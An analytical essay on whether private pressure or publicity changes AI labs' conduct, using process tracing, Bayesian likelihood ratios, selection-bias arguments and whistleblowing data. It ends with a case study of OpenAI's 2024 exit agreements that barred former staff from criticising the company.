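# Does only publicity move AI labs? Selection bias and the problem of attributing changes

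## The claim that only publicity moves AI labs, and how to test it

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People often want these companies to change something, such as a weak safety test, a contract that keeps former staff quiet, or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Some apply private pressure, trying to change the company's conduct out of public view. For example, an employee might write to a manager, an investor might raise the matter at a meeting, or an outside tester might send in a list of faults. Others use publicity, exposing the company's conduct through the press, social media, open letters or public campaigns.

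Some critics have concluded that only publicity moves AI labs. Their typical example is a lab that ignored a complaint for months, then gave way within days of a news report. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that yields to a private request has little reason to announce it, and a company that changes course after a news report may have decided to do so before any reporter called.

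### Three versions of the claim

In its strong form, the claim is that private pressure never works and that labs change only when somebody exposes them. This makes publicity necessary for change but not sufficient, so a failed campaign is no evidence against the strong claim. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the use of AI, according to the polling organisation Pew, yet Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) found little sign that this was changing how the companies' chief executives talk. That finding is consistent with the strong claim. It is also evidence about talk rather than conduct, and general dislike puts less pressure on a company than the exposure of a particular act. One solid example of a quiet fix would refute the strong claim. A quiet fix is a change that a company made after a private request and that was never publicly credited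 to the request.

A milder version of the claim is that private pressure rarely works. A single private request that led to a fix can't refute this, because it is a claim about a rate. Testing it would require knowing how many private requests were made and what share succeeded, and nobody outside the companies has those figures.

The last version of the claim is that private requests do sometimes succeed, but only because the company fears that the person asking will go public if refused. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any employee could in principle talk to a reporter. The most useful cases would be requests from people whom publicity would also hurt. An investor whose shares would lose value in a scandal can't easily threaten to start one, so if labs agree to investors' requests, they probably have some reason other than fear of publicity.

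Which version is true affects what a worried employee should do. If private pressure never works, writing to a manager first wastes time. If it works when backed by the threat of publicity, the employee should write to the manager first and keep the option of going public.

### Who prefers publicity and who prefers persuasion

The best argument for publicity is financial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have limited his "freedom to speak up". He and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. According to Time, the signatories argued that all AI labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that researchers in the industry should therefore have a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI without fear of reprisal. If they are right about the incentives,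 a private complaint goes to someone who stands to lose by acting on it. Publicity gives that person something to lose by doing nothing. The argument is strongest for expensive fixes, since a lab has much less financial reason to refuse a cheap one.

Samuel Buteau, who writes as Ishual, and Mateusz Bagiński wrote *Safety researchers should take a public stance* for people who joined labs to make them safer. They mean staff who think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction, and who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current path. This case for publicity doesn't need the strong claim, because no manager at a single lab could grant a ban, however open to private argument.

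Tyler Johnston campaigns in public for a living, but he also worries about the incentives such campaigns create. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that applies the tactics of animal-rights campaigns to AI companies. In a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, he explains how public pressure can work against much larger companies. But in an earlier essay, *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* (2023), he warned that campaigns can easily push companies "to do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better". His example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies, the documents in which labs commit themselves to safety measures as their models grow more capable. The campaign's advertisements quoted lab leaders' own admissions that AI could end in catastrophe. Johnston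 feared that leaders would stop admitting this, and that labs would stop publishing imperfect safety policies if doing so drew more criticism than publishing nothing. He contrasted this with the animal-welfare group Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a partial reform to show Popeyes and its competitors that progress would bring praise.

A reader replied that campaigners should use more rewards and more penalties, and doubted that there could ever be too much pressure. Johnston answered from his own work on cage-free eggs. In his experience, activists who called that reform a scam had only spread the belief that it was meaningless, despite evidence that it cut the hours hens spend suffering by nearly half. The reader conceded the narrow point about attacking small improvements. Neither was arguing about whether private pressure works. Johnston worries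 that publicity moves companies in directions campaigners did not choose, and someone who thinks private requests are hopeless can share that worry.

People who prefer private persuasion complain instead that public attacks make a company worse at listening. Outsiders often don't know a lab's plans or constraints, so they publicly demand the wrong things and employees learn to discount what they say. Staff who sympathise with the critics may quit, leaving the company with the people least inclined to hear the next argument. A private conversation also lets an executive change course without conceding anything to an opponent. Labs have their own reasons to prefer privacy. OpenAI describes internal channels for staff concerns, including an anonymous hotline. It encourages staff to raise concerns but prohibits them from revealing trade secrets. The hotline's existence doesn't show how often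 calls to it change anything.

None of these people explicitly defends the strong claim that only publicity moves AI labs. It tends to come up after a defeat. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within days, some safety advocates concluded that years of friendly relations with the company had achieved nothing. Even then, several of them wanted to keep cooperating while adding pressure.

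### Four explanations and three effects

Suppose a newspaper reports a fault in a lab's model on Monday and the lab fixes it on Thursday. Publicity may have caused the fix. So may private pressure, if a large customer had been complaining since spring and happened to persuade the lab that week. The lab may also have decided on the fix before the report, which is the planned-anyway explanation. Or several of these causes may have combined.

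The claim that the newspaper caused the fix depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the publicity. We can only infer this, not observe it, and combined causes make the inference harder in two ways. In some cases, neither cause is enough alone. An engineer's memo might have persuaded colleagues to write the fix, and the newspaper might have persuaded executives to release it. If either had been missing, the fault would have remained. In other cases, called overdetermination, each cause might have been enough alone. If the customer threatened to cancel its contract on the same Monday, the fix would still have come if only one of them, the newspaper or the customer, had been absent. A simple counterfactual test then counts neither as a cause, although something plainly caused the fix.

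Overdetermination can make the strong claim about publicity look true when it is false. In the example, the claim is false because the customer's private ultimatum would have led to the fix even without the news report. But an outsider sees only a news report followed by a fix.

The causes of real events are usually at least this hard to separate. When public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) pointed to both a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic and calls by AI companies' chief executives for a slowdown.

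Publicity can affect whether a lab makes a change, when it does so, and how far the change goes. A lab might have scheduled a fix for its teenage users for June. After a critical report in March, it releases the fix at once and extends it to adults. Teenagers would have got the fix anyway, but publicity brought it forward by three months and may be the entire reason adults got it too. A spokesperson who says "we were already working on this" and a campaigner who says "they moved because of us" would both be telling the truth. Only an effect on whether the change happened at all supports the strong claim. An effect on timing can still matter a great deal if the product was hurting people in the meantime.

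### Process tracing

Political scientists face the same problem when they try to explain a single war or a single tax reform. The method that many of them use is process tracing: testing rival explanations of one event by checking what evidence each predicts inside the chain of events. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests beginning with a good narrative or a timeline, and then sorts the evidence into four tests. They differ in whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and in whether passing is enough to confirm it. For a lab that changed a policy after a news report, they might look like this:

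- Straw in the wind: the lab announced the change three days after the report. This makes publicity somewhat more plausible as the cause and settles nothing, since labs announce changes all the time.
- Hoop: the lab must have made its decision after it learned that a report was coming. If the new policy was already in force before then, publicity drops out as an explanation. If it wasn't, publicity stays in the running and no more.
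- Smoking gun: an executive wrote to staff, "Change this today, the story is killing us." Finding the message all but confirms publicity as the cause. Failing to find it means little, because executives also use the telephone.
- Doubly decisive: board minutes record a vote against the change a week before the first press enquiry, and a reversal a week later with the coming story as the only new item on the agenda. This confirms publicity and eliminates the planned-anyway explanation in one go.

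Doubly decisive evidence is rare in social science, and Collier notes that researchers more often build it by combining weaker tests. His running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes rules out two suspects in a killing and concludes that the remaining one, a racehorse, did it, based on clues that would each be weak alone. Collier adds that the same clue can count as a different test depending on what the investigator assumes. An unusual knife found on the dead man is a smoking gun if such knives are extraordinary, but a straw in the wind if they are merely odd. The speed of a policy reversal also has to be interpreted this way. A reversal within a day is strong evidence of outside pressure if the company normally takes months to change a policy, but weak evidence if it changes its policies every week.

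Ruling out explanations by elimination works only when no more than one of them can be true. Sherry Zaks argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (2017) that such mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, and that the same evidence can support different conclusions once a researcher allows for other relationships between explanations. For example, proof that an employee privately pressed an AI lab for a change doesn't rule out newspaper coverage as a cause, because both may have been needed.

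One solution is to treat the mixtures as separate explanations. Fairfield and Charman (2017) do this in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* to explain why presidents break their promises on economic policy. They turn two possible motives into five rival hypotheses, ranging from "predominantly" one motive, through an equal mixture, to "predominantly" the other. They admit that words like "mostly" are hard to define precisely. For AI labs, the three effects of publicity allow more precise wording. For example, a dated schedule could support or refute the hypothesis that the company would have made the same change in June and the report brought it forward to March.

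### Bayes' rule in odds form

Fairfield and Charman think that the four named tests are unnecessary, because evidence always confirms an explanation to some degree and never simply passes or fails it. They prefer to apply Bayes' rule directly. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In the notation of Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem*:

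O(H | e) = L(e | H) × O(H)

O(H) stands for the odds on a hypothesis H before taking evidence e into account, and O(H | e) for the odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, P(e | H) / P(e | not H), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Odds of O correspond to a probability of O / (1 + O).

Suppose the odds are even, 1 to 1, that a lab had planned a fix before anyone in the press asked about it. Then an internal draft of the fix turns up, reliably dated to before the first press enquiry. If such a draft is ten times more likely to turn up when the lab had planned the fix than when it had not, the odds of a plan rise to 10 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%.

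Now suppose the only evidence is a spokesperson's statement that the company was already working on a fix. A company with a real plan would almost certainly say this. A company without one would very probably say it too, because the statement is easy to make and outsiders can't check it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds barely change. The table gives invented but reasonable numbers for these cases and two others, all starting from even odds.

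| Evidence | Probability if planned | Probability under the rival explanation | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated draft from before the first enquiry | 80% | 8% | 10 | 91% |
| Bare statement, "we were already working on it" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Dated draft, where staff had pressed for the fix and managers had refused | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
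| No draft comes to light, where outsiders see one draft in twenty | 96% | 99.6% | 0.96 | 49% |

The case of the refused staff shows why the rival explanation needs to be stated precisely. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is damning if the only other suspect is a stranger, but far less so if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse with access to the wardrobe. Similarly, a dated draft is strong evidence against the claim that nobody at the lab had thought about the problem until a reporter called, but almost none against the claim that a worried employee wrote the draft, managers shelved it, and the news report revived it.

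Finding a draft would be a smoking gun and would greatly raise the probability of a plan, but not finding one barely lowers it, because most internal drafts never become public whether or not a plan existed. The absence would mean much more to someone with full access to the company's files. With the same 80% and 8%, a thorough search that found nothing would cut the probability of a plan from 50% to about 18%.

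Fairfield and Charman recommend also trying starting odds other than even. A reader who starts with a 20% chance that the company had a plan reaches 71% after taking the draft into account, and one who starts at 80% reaches 98%. The two still disagree, but by less than before. They should agree on the likelihood ratio even where they disagree about the company, so the ratio is often the more useful number to report.

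Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this scale, the draft weighs 10 decibels. They suggest treating about 30 as decisive, which corresponds to a ratio of 1,000, so even a good dated draft falls well short. The spokesperson's statement weighs about a quarter of a decibel, less than the one decibel they cite as the smallest difference a person can reliably judge. Three pieces of evidence with a ratio of ten each would reach 30 decibels, provided that each adds something new. Accounts from two former employees may meet that condition if both remember the same meeting, but mostly not if both read about it in the same newspaper.

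Testimony shows only that a source said something, and its weight depends on how likely that source would be to say it under each explanation. OpenAI says its staff hotline dates from April 2024. This is also a company's account of itself, but it deserves more weight than "we were already working on it", because employees would know whether the hotline existed that month and could contradict a false date. A company doesn't run that risk when it describes what its executives privately intended.

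All these numbers are judgments, and Fairfield and Charman warn that assigning them to this kind of evidence involves a lot of arbitrariness. But two people who disagree about whether publicity caused a fix can use the arithmetic to find out whether they differ about the company's character, how often labs write drafts they never use, or whether the date on the document is genuine.

### When the clock starts

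Most of these tests depend on when the company first learned that exposure was likely. This is usually before publication, since reporters ask for comment first, and the company can act in the meantime.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document whose rules permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In the story, which Global News (2025) carried, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirtation and romance after receiving questions from Reuters earlier that month. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) dates the story to August 14. Dating the publicity from that day would rule it out as the cause, because the deletion came first, but publicity passes the hoop test if it is dated from Reuters' first enquiry. Meta's account is also better evidence than most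 corporate statements, because a company that wanted credit for acting on its own initiative would be unlikely to volunteer that a reporter's questions came first.

The enquiry was a private message, and Meta deleted the passages before anything had appeared in print. If the questions prompted this, Meta was responding to the threat of publicity rather than to publicity itself. The larger changes came after publication. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta then blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers and restricted minors' access to personas such as "Step Mom". A spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes". The order of events suggests that the questions were enough to get a few passages deleted and that publication affected how far Meta went. Timing alone is weak evidence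 for the second inference, because work on the wider restrictions could have begun when the questions arrived.

A company's first warning may come before any press enquiry. An employee may tell a manager that she will go to the newspapers, or a researcher may report a flaw and say when he will publish it. Timing should be measured from whichever warning reached the company first. A draft dated between that warning and publication is weak evidence, because a company scrambling to get ahead of a story would also produce one. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, however long before the headline it was written. In Meta's case, "earlier this month" leaves a window of up to two weeks, and a draft from that window could fit either explanation.

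## How cases get into the public record, and what that hides

Process tracing can help explain one reversal at one company. But the claim that only publicity moves AI labs is about every change at every lab, and people usually support it with a list of such reversals. The list may mislead even if every entry is accurate, because a concern has to get through several stages before outsiders hear of it.

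### The stages of a concern

Suppose an engineer at a lab thinks a safety test is too weak and tells her manager. If the company strengthens the test, she has no reason to go further, and few people outside the company learn of it. If the company refuses, she may drop the matter, try someone more senior, resign, or go to a newspaper. Even then, the company may refuse, and whatever it decides, people may have forgotten the episode a year later.

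Most whistleblowers first raise their concern inside their organisation. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) used advisers' notes to trace each attempt to raise a concern by 868 people who had called the advice line of Public Concern at Work, a British charity. On the first attempt, 89.6% went to someone inside their organisation, usually a line manager, and 0.5% went to the media. The share who went outside rose to 23.8% on the second attempt and 35.9% on the third, but they mostly went to a regulator, a professional body or something similar. Only 0.4% of second attempts went to the media. A complaint to a regulator is still private pressure as long as the public doesn't hear of it, so publicity was rare even among people who tried again.

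Similarly, Posner (2015) summarises a paper in which 92% of whistleblowers first reported misconduct internally and only 20% ever reported it outside the company. None of these figures comes from AI labs, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, says in its campaign post *Call on AI Companies* that it expects the same pattern there.

Campaigners and lawmakers also encourage people to raise concerns privately first. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that Kokotajlo and others signed in June 2024, asks labs not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information "after other processes have failed". It accepts that staff should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, once an adequate one exists. The current text of the EU whistleblower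 directive (European Union, 2024) generally protects people who go public only if they have already reported to the authorities, with or without telling their employer, and nobody took appropriate action in time. There are exceptions, for example where the public is in imminent danger.

If everyone tried to persuade labs privately first and went public only when that failed, every public case would include a failed private attempt, even if private attempts nearly always worked. Similarly, if a hospital operates only on patients whom drugs have failed to cure, a visitor who sees only the surgical ward will think drugs rarely work.

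Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a familiar sequence at technology companies: idealistic employees run into roadblocks internally, and some then talk to a reporter or sign an open letter. This may fairly describe the employees reporters meet, but those who run into no roadblocks have no reason to contact a reporter.

Statistics can mislead in the same way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards to people whose tips lead to successful enforcement, and according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, 75% of those who received awards in fiscal year 2021 had first raised their concerns internally. Employees whose companies had fixed the problem would have had little to take to the SEC, so the figure can't show how often internal complaints work. It also suggests that about a quarter of recipients went straight to the SEC,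 so no internal complaint had failed in their cases.

Protect, formerly Public Concern at Work, examined three scandals, including the British Post Office's prosecution of branch managers on evidence from faulty software. In all three, senior managers had ignored whistleblowers. Protect assumes in its model that listening to them might have averted the scandals, though it concedes that nobody can ever prove this. But a study of scandals would find ignored warnings even if most managers listened, because a problem that managers fix in time rarely becomes a scandal.

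Vandekerckhove and Phillips admit that their own sample leans towards failures, because people whose complaints succeed seldom need an advice line. They think the problem is worse in studies that draw on court files or media reports. One study they cite examined 33 legal cases in which companies had fired employees for whistleblowing. It found that those who had complained internally were usually ineffective, which is unsurprising because the sample included only people who had been fired.

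### Selection on the dependent variable

Selection on the dependent variable means choosing cases because they have the outcome a study is trying to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how this can mislead. Researchers had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control of workers and unions. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. But they had looked only at fast growers, which gave them "only half the information needed", because they didn't know whether governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour too.

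Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. In her wider sample of developing countries it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments of slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as those of fast-growing ones.

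The East Asian result also shows how selection can go unnoticed. A specialist who studies East Asia hasn't chosen its countries for their growth, but they grew by 5.2% a year on average while African countries grew by 1.0%, so choosing by region came close to choosing by growth. Similarly, a researcher studying AI labs who collects every reversal reported in the press hasn't deliberately excluded quiet fixes, but the press seldom reports them. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, count this as selection bias too, whether the selection happens in the design of a study or in the world.

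Dion (2011) offers a good reply to Geddes in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, arguing that choosing cases by their outcome is the right way to test whether a condition is necessary. To test the theory that revolutions happen only when a state is in crisis, we should collect revolutions and check each for a crisis. Crises without revolutions don't matter, because a crisis can be necessary for a revolution without being enough to cause one.

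The strong claim about AI labs is that publicity is necessary for change. A critic can test this by collecting changes at labs and checking whether publicity preceded each one, provided the collection would include changes with or without publicity, as a company's internal log of policy changes would. In a collection of news stories, publicity precedes nearly every change because publicity is how the changes got into the collection.

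Dion and Geddes also interpret the same data on revolutions differently. Geddes tested part of the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory, that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. In Latin American countries with the social structure the theory requires, she counted seven serious military defeats not followed by a revolution within 20 years, two revolutions with no recent defeat, and one revolution, in Bolivia, that did follow a defeat. Geddes thinks the seven defeats cast doubt on the theory. Dion considers them irrelevant if the theory is only that threats are necessary for revolution, in which case the two revolutions without a defeat could refute it. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) adds that the data support the theory if it is only that threats make revolution more likely. Revolution followed one of the eight defeats, but occurred in only two of the far more numerous periods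 without a defeat.

Testing the milder claim, that private pressure rarely works on AI labs, also requires knowing how often labs change without publicity.

### Two worlds with the same public record

The public record could look the same whether labs fix many of the concerns staff raise privately or very few, as an invented example shows. In each of two imaginary worlds, staff at AI labs raise 100 concerns privately. In World A, the labs quietly fix 40 of them, and outsiders learn of two of those fixes. In World B, the labs quietly fix only two, and outsiders learn of both. In each world, staff make public 12 of the concerns the labs had refused to fix, and the labs then fix six of those.

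| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that staff raise privately | 100 | 100 |
| Quiet fixes | 40 | 2 |
| Quiet fixes that outsiders learn of | 2 | 2 |
| Refusals | 60 | 98 |
| Refused concerns that become public | 12 | 12 |
| Fixes after publicity | 6 | 6 |
| Refused concerns that never become public | 48 | 86 |
| All changes that outsiders know of | 8 | 8 |
| Success rate of private requests | 40% | 2% |

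Outsiders in both worlds know of eight changes, six of which followed publicity, so they might conclude that publicity accounts for three quarters of all changes. That is true in World B, but in World A only 13% of the labs' 46 changes followed publicity.

Since both worlds produce the same record, its likelihood ratio between them is 1, and it shouldn't change anyone's odds on which world we live in. The number of quiet fixes that outsiders know of is the product of three quantities:

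known quiet fixes = private attempts × private success rate × disclosure rate

In World A, labs quietly fix 40% of 100 problems, and 5% of those fixes become public (100 × 0.40 × 0.05). In World B, they quietly fix only 2%, but every fix becomes public (100 × 0.02 × 1). Both worlds produce two public cases. Since we can see only those cases and not the underlying rates, we can explain them equally well by assuming that quiet fixes are rare or that they rarely become public.

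World B is less realistic than World A in one respect, because outsiders surely don't learn of every quiet fix. But that doesn't make World A correct. If outsiders learned of one quiet fix in five, the two known cases would imply ten in all and a private success rate of 10%.

The strong claim, that only publicity moves AI labs, is false in both worlds because labs in each fix some problems without publicity. The milder claim is true only in World B, and we can't tell from the public record which world we are in.

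Suppose the labs had already planned three of the six fixes that followed publicity. Publicity then caused three of the eight known changes rather than six, and its success rate falls from 50% to 25% (three of 12 cases). Credit for the other three fixes depends on why the labs planned them. If the original private complaints had persuaded the labs, which were just slow to act, then private pressure succeeded 43 times in World A and five times in World B, and it caused five of the eight known changes. If the labs planned the fixes for their own reasons, neither kind of pressure deserves credit for them, and the private success rates stay at 40% and 2%.

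A lab may also have planned its quiet fixes before anyone complained. If that was true of half of them, private pressure caused a fix 20% of the time in World A and 1% in World B. People who discount the effect of newspaper coverage because a lab may have planned the change anyway should discount the effect of private requests for the same reason.

### Why success rates before and after publicity are not comparable

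The success rates of publicity and private requests can't be fairly compared in either world, because private requests were tried on all 100 concerns and publicity only on those the labs had already refused to address. Publicity works 50% of the time in both worlds, while private requests work 40% of the time in World A and 2% in World B. Comparing these rates directly would make publicity look only slightly more effective than private requests in World A and 25 times as effective in World B.

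Suppose that half of the 100 concerns in World A need a cheap fix and half need an expensive one. Private requests lead to 40 of the cheap fixes and none of the expensive ones, leaving 10 concerns that are cheap to fix and 50 that are expensive. If staff make 12 of these public without regard to cost, about two will be cheap to fix and ten expensive. At least four of the six fixes that follow publicity must then be expensive. So publicity could be producing expensive fixes that private requests can't, even though the overall success rates, 50% for publicity and 40% for private requests, look similar.

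But the public cases make publicity look more effective than it is, because staff don't choose at random which refusals to make public. They are more likely to go to a reporter when they have good documents, or when the company already seems close to giving way. Publicity might have worked in half of the 12 public cases, but in far fewer of the 48 private ones if staff had made those public too. The company has also had longer to think by the time a story appears, so another private request in the same week might have worked too.

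Researchers who study economic sanctions face the same difficulty. Nooruddin (2011) criticised earlier studies because their data included only sanctions that governments had imposed, and not those they had considered but decided against. Drezner (2003) explains in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede before they start, so most successes should come after a government threatens sanctions but before it imposes them. Sanctions then look ineffective partly because the countries most willing to concede did so before any were imposed.

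Labs may behave the same way. A company that fears a damaging story may give in before anyone writes one, and outsiders who hear of the change at all will credit private pressure. Labs could have made some of the 40 quiet fixes in World A because they feared publicity. Those fixes would still refute the strong claim, but not the version in which private requests succeed only because the company fears exposure.

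### Other gaps in the record

Private pressure may well have successes that outsiders never hear about, but most of its failures are hidden too, so its defenders can't assume that the hidden cases are mostly successes. In World A, outsiders never hear of 48 refusals, and in World B they never hear of 86. An employee who gives up usually leaves as little trace as one who gets her way, and a contract that forbids criticism of the company can keep a former employee from describing the refusal.

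People also forget public campaigns that failed, which makes publicity look more effective. If outsiders remembered only one of the six failures in the example, publicity would seem to have succeeded in six cases out of seven, or 86%. They do remember some failures, and a firing is easier to remember than an unanswered open letter. Platformer's article mentioned both Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google fired from its AI ethics team, and the Meta whistleblower Frances Haugen, and it noted that companies often respond to such disputes by eliminating the team in a reorganisation.

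A case study's conclusion can also depend on when the researcher stops looking. Geddes cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied inflation in Chile up to 1961. It had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that competing groups would learn in time that pushing prices up was futile. Figures for the following decade showed no sign that they had. Similarly, if a case study ends on the day a lab announces a new policy, the case will count as a win for publicity even if the lab drops the policy a year later. A lab can also undo a fix it made quietly, and people outside the lab may not notice.

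Companies like to look responsive, which can bias the public record towards private pressure. A lab has little reason to say that an employee had to ask three times, but it may be glad to present an improvement as its own idea or the result of a friendly conversation. AIWI's campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies shows how hard such cases are to classify. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI lobbied both publicly and privately. When Anthropic said it would publish its policy, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed that it seemed to be doing so without direct pressure from regulators or a public scandal. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had then updated its own policy, and noted that the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, had mandated whistleblower protections at AI companies.

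The public campaign, the private lobbying, the new laws and, for OpenAI, a competitor's example could each have contributed to the changes. A critic could count both changes as wins for publicity, and the companies could call them voluntary. Koch's praise is weak evidence for either view, because AIWI had promised to commend companies that became more transparent. The campaign also got at least one hostile response, a cease-and-desist letter. The Information didn't name the company that sent it, so readers can identify the companies that made changes but not the one involved in the clearest failure.

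### What the record can establish

A single fix made without publicity would refute the strong claim that only publicity moves AI labs. Proving such a case requires evidence that a request came before the decision and influenced it, and that public exposure hadn't already pushed the company into it. A former employee's statement that the company listened isn't enough. A few well-documented examples would be enough, even if they were unrepresentative.

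Public cases are also good evidence of how companies make decisions. Geddes thinks that studies of cases chosen by outcome are ideal for working out in detail how something happened and for suggesting possible causes, although they can't test those causes by themselves. If leaked emails show that a manager rejected a complaint because the fix would delay a product, we learn one way private pressure fails, but not how common it is.

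That requires the number of private attempts. Suppose we know there were 100, as in the two worlds, but know their outcomes only from the public record. The record contains two private successes and 12 private failures, and the outcomes of the other 86 are unknown. The private success rate could therefore be anything from 2% to 88%. With 1,000 attempts and the same record, it could be anything from 0.2% to 98.8%. Documenting another 100 cases in which a lab refused in private and gave way after publicity would lower the top of that range to 88.8% and leave the bottom at 0.2%.

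Some companies may already have the missing numbers. The European Union's directive requires organisations to keep records of every report they receive under it, though for no longer than necessary. But the yearly statistics it requests from member states cover only reports to the authorities, so they leave out reports that a company resolved internally. The directive also covers only breaches of certain laws, and many worries about AI safety don't involve breaking any law. In the United States, the SEC has stopped publishing the share of tips that people first raised internally, according to a JD Supra article. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* found in 2025 that five of the six AI companies it examined did not even publish their whistleblowing policies.

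A small random sample of those internal records would be more useful than a long list of public fights. Suppose an auditor in each world draws ten of the 100 private concerns at random and checks what the company did about them. In World A, the auditor would find four quiet fixes on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. In World B, that chance would be about 81%. Finding none would be more than 180 times as likely in World B, whereas the eight changes in the public record are equally likely in both worlds.

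## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI released most of its former employees from contracts that forbade them to criticise the company, six days after the news site Vox revealed the contracts. Former employees had given Vox hundreds of pages of company papers, so outsiders can check more of this story than usual. The contracts also kept people from describing what they had tried to change at OpenAI, which hid some of the evidence needed to judge whether private pressure works.

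### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI's staff often receive most of their expected pay as equity, a stake in the company. The equity vests, or becomes the employee's property, in stages. Because OpenAI is private, employees can't sell their equity on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional company-organised sale. One such sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024, and a departing employee's vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

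On May 17, 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that leavers had to promise never to criticise OpenAI, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Companies that want this kind of promise usually offer extra money for it, but OpenAI offered leavers only what they had already earned.

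OpenAI's ban on criticism by departing staff predates its threat to their equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, traces the ban back to at least 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit whose staff had no equity to lose. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, dated the equity provision to 2019.

### From private objections to a general release

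Some departing employees objected privately before Vox published anything. In spring 2024, one asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the company warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Vox found that most departing employees gave in. After one refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers.

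Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later signed the "right to warn" letter, had left by mid-April without signing the exit agreement. In a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this meant giving up about $85 for every $15 the family kept. He wasn't yet sure what he would say about OpenAI and was "a bit scared of media attention".

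Events then moved quickly:

- **May 17:** Vox published Piper's first report. A spokesperson then told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."
- **May 18:** Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on social media for the equity provision and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". He added that the team was "already in the process of fixing the standard exit paperwork" and had been for about a month. Former employees who were worried about an agreement they had signed could contact him.
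- **By May 22:** Kwon told staff in a message, which somebody leaked to Vox, "The team did catch this ~month ago."
- **May 22:** Vox published the company papers. OpenAI announced that it was dropping non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual.
- **May 23:** OpenAI wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of them.

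Each private objection had concerned only one person's exit agreement. As far as the public record shows, these objections led to minor concessions at most, and the ban on criticism stayed in the standard agreement.

### What the leaked documents prove

A separation letter let departing employees keep their vested equity only if they signed a release within 60 days. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice president of people, signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement containing the secrecy terms. On April 10, 2023, Altman signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages the equity. These papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could sell in a tender offer.

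The emails to leavers also show that the equity provision was in active use, whereas Altman, in his apology, described it only as something in the company's old exit documents. His statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity may well be true, and nothing in the documents contradicts it. But equity that the owner can never sell is worth little, and OpenAI had told at least one leaver that he would be unable to sell unless he signed. Vox couldn't establish who had authorised that threat.

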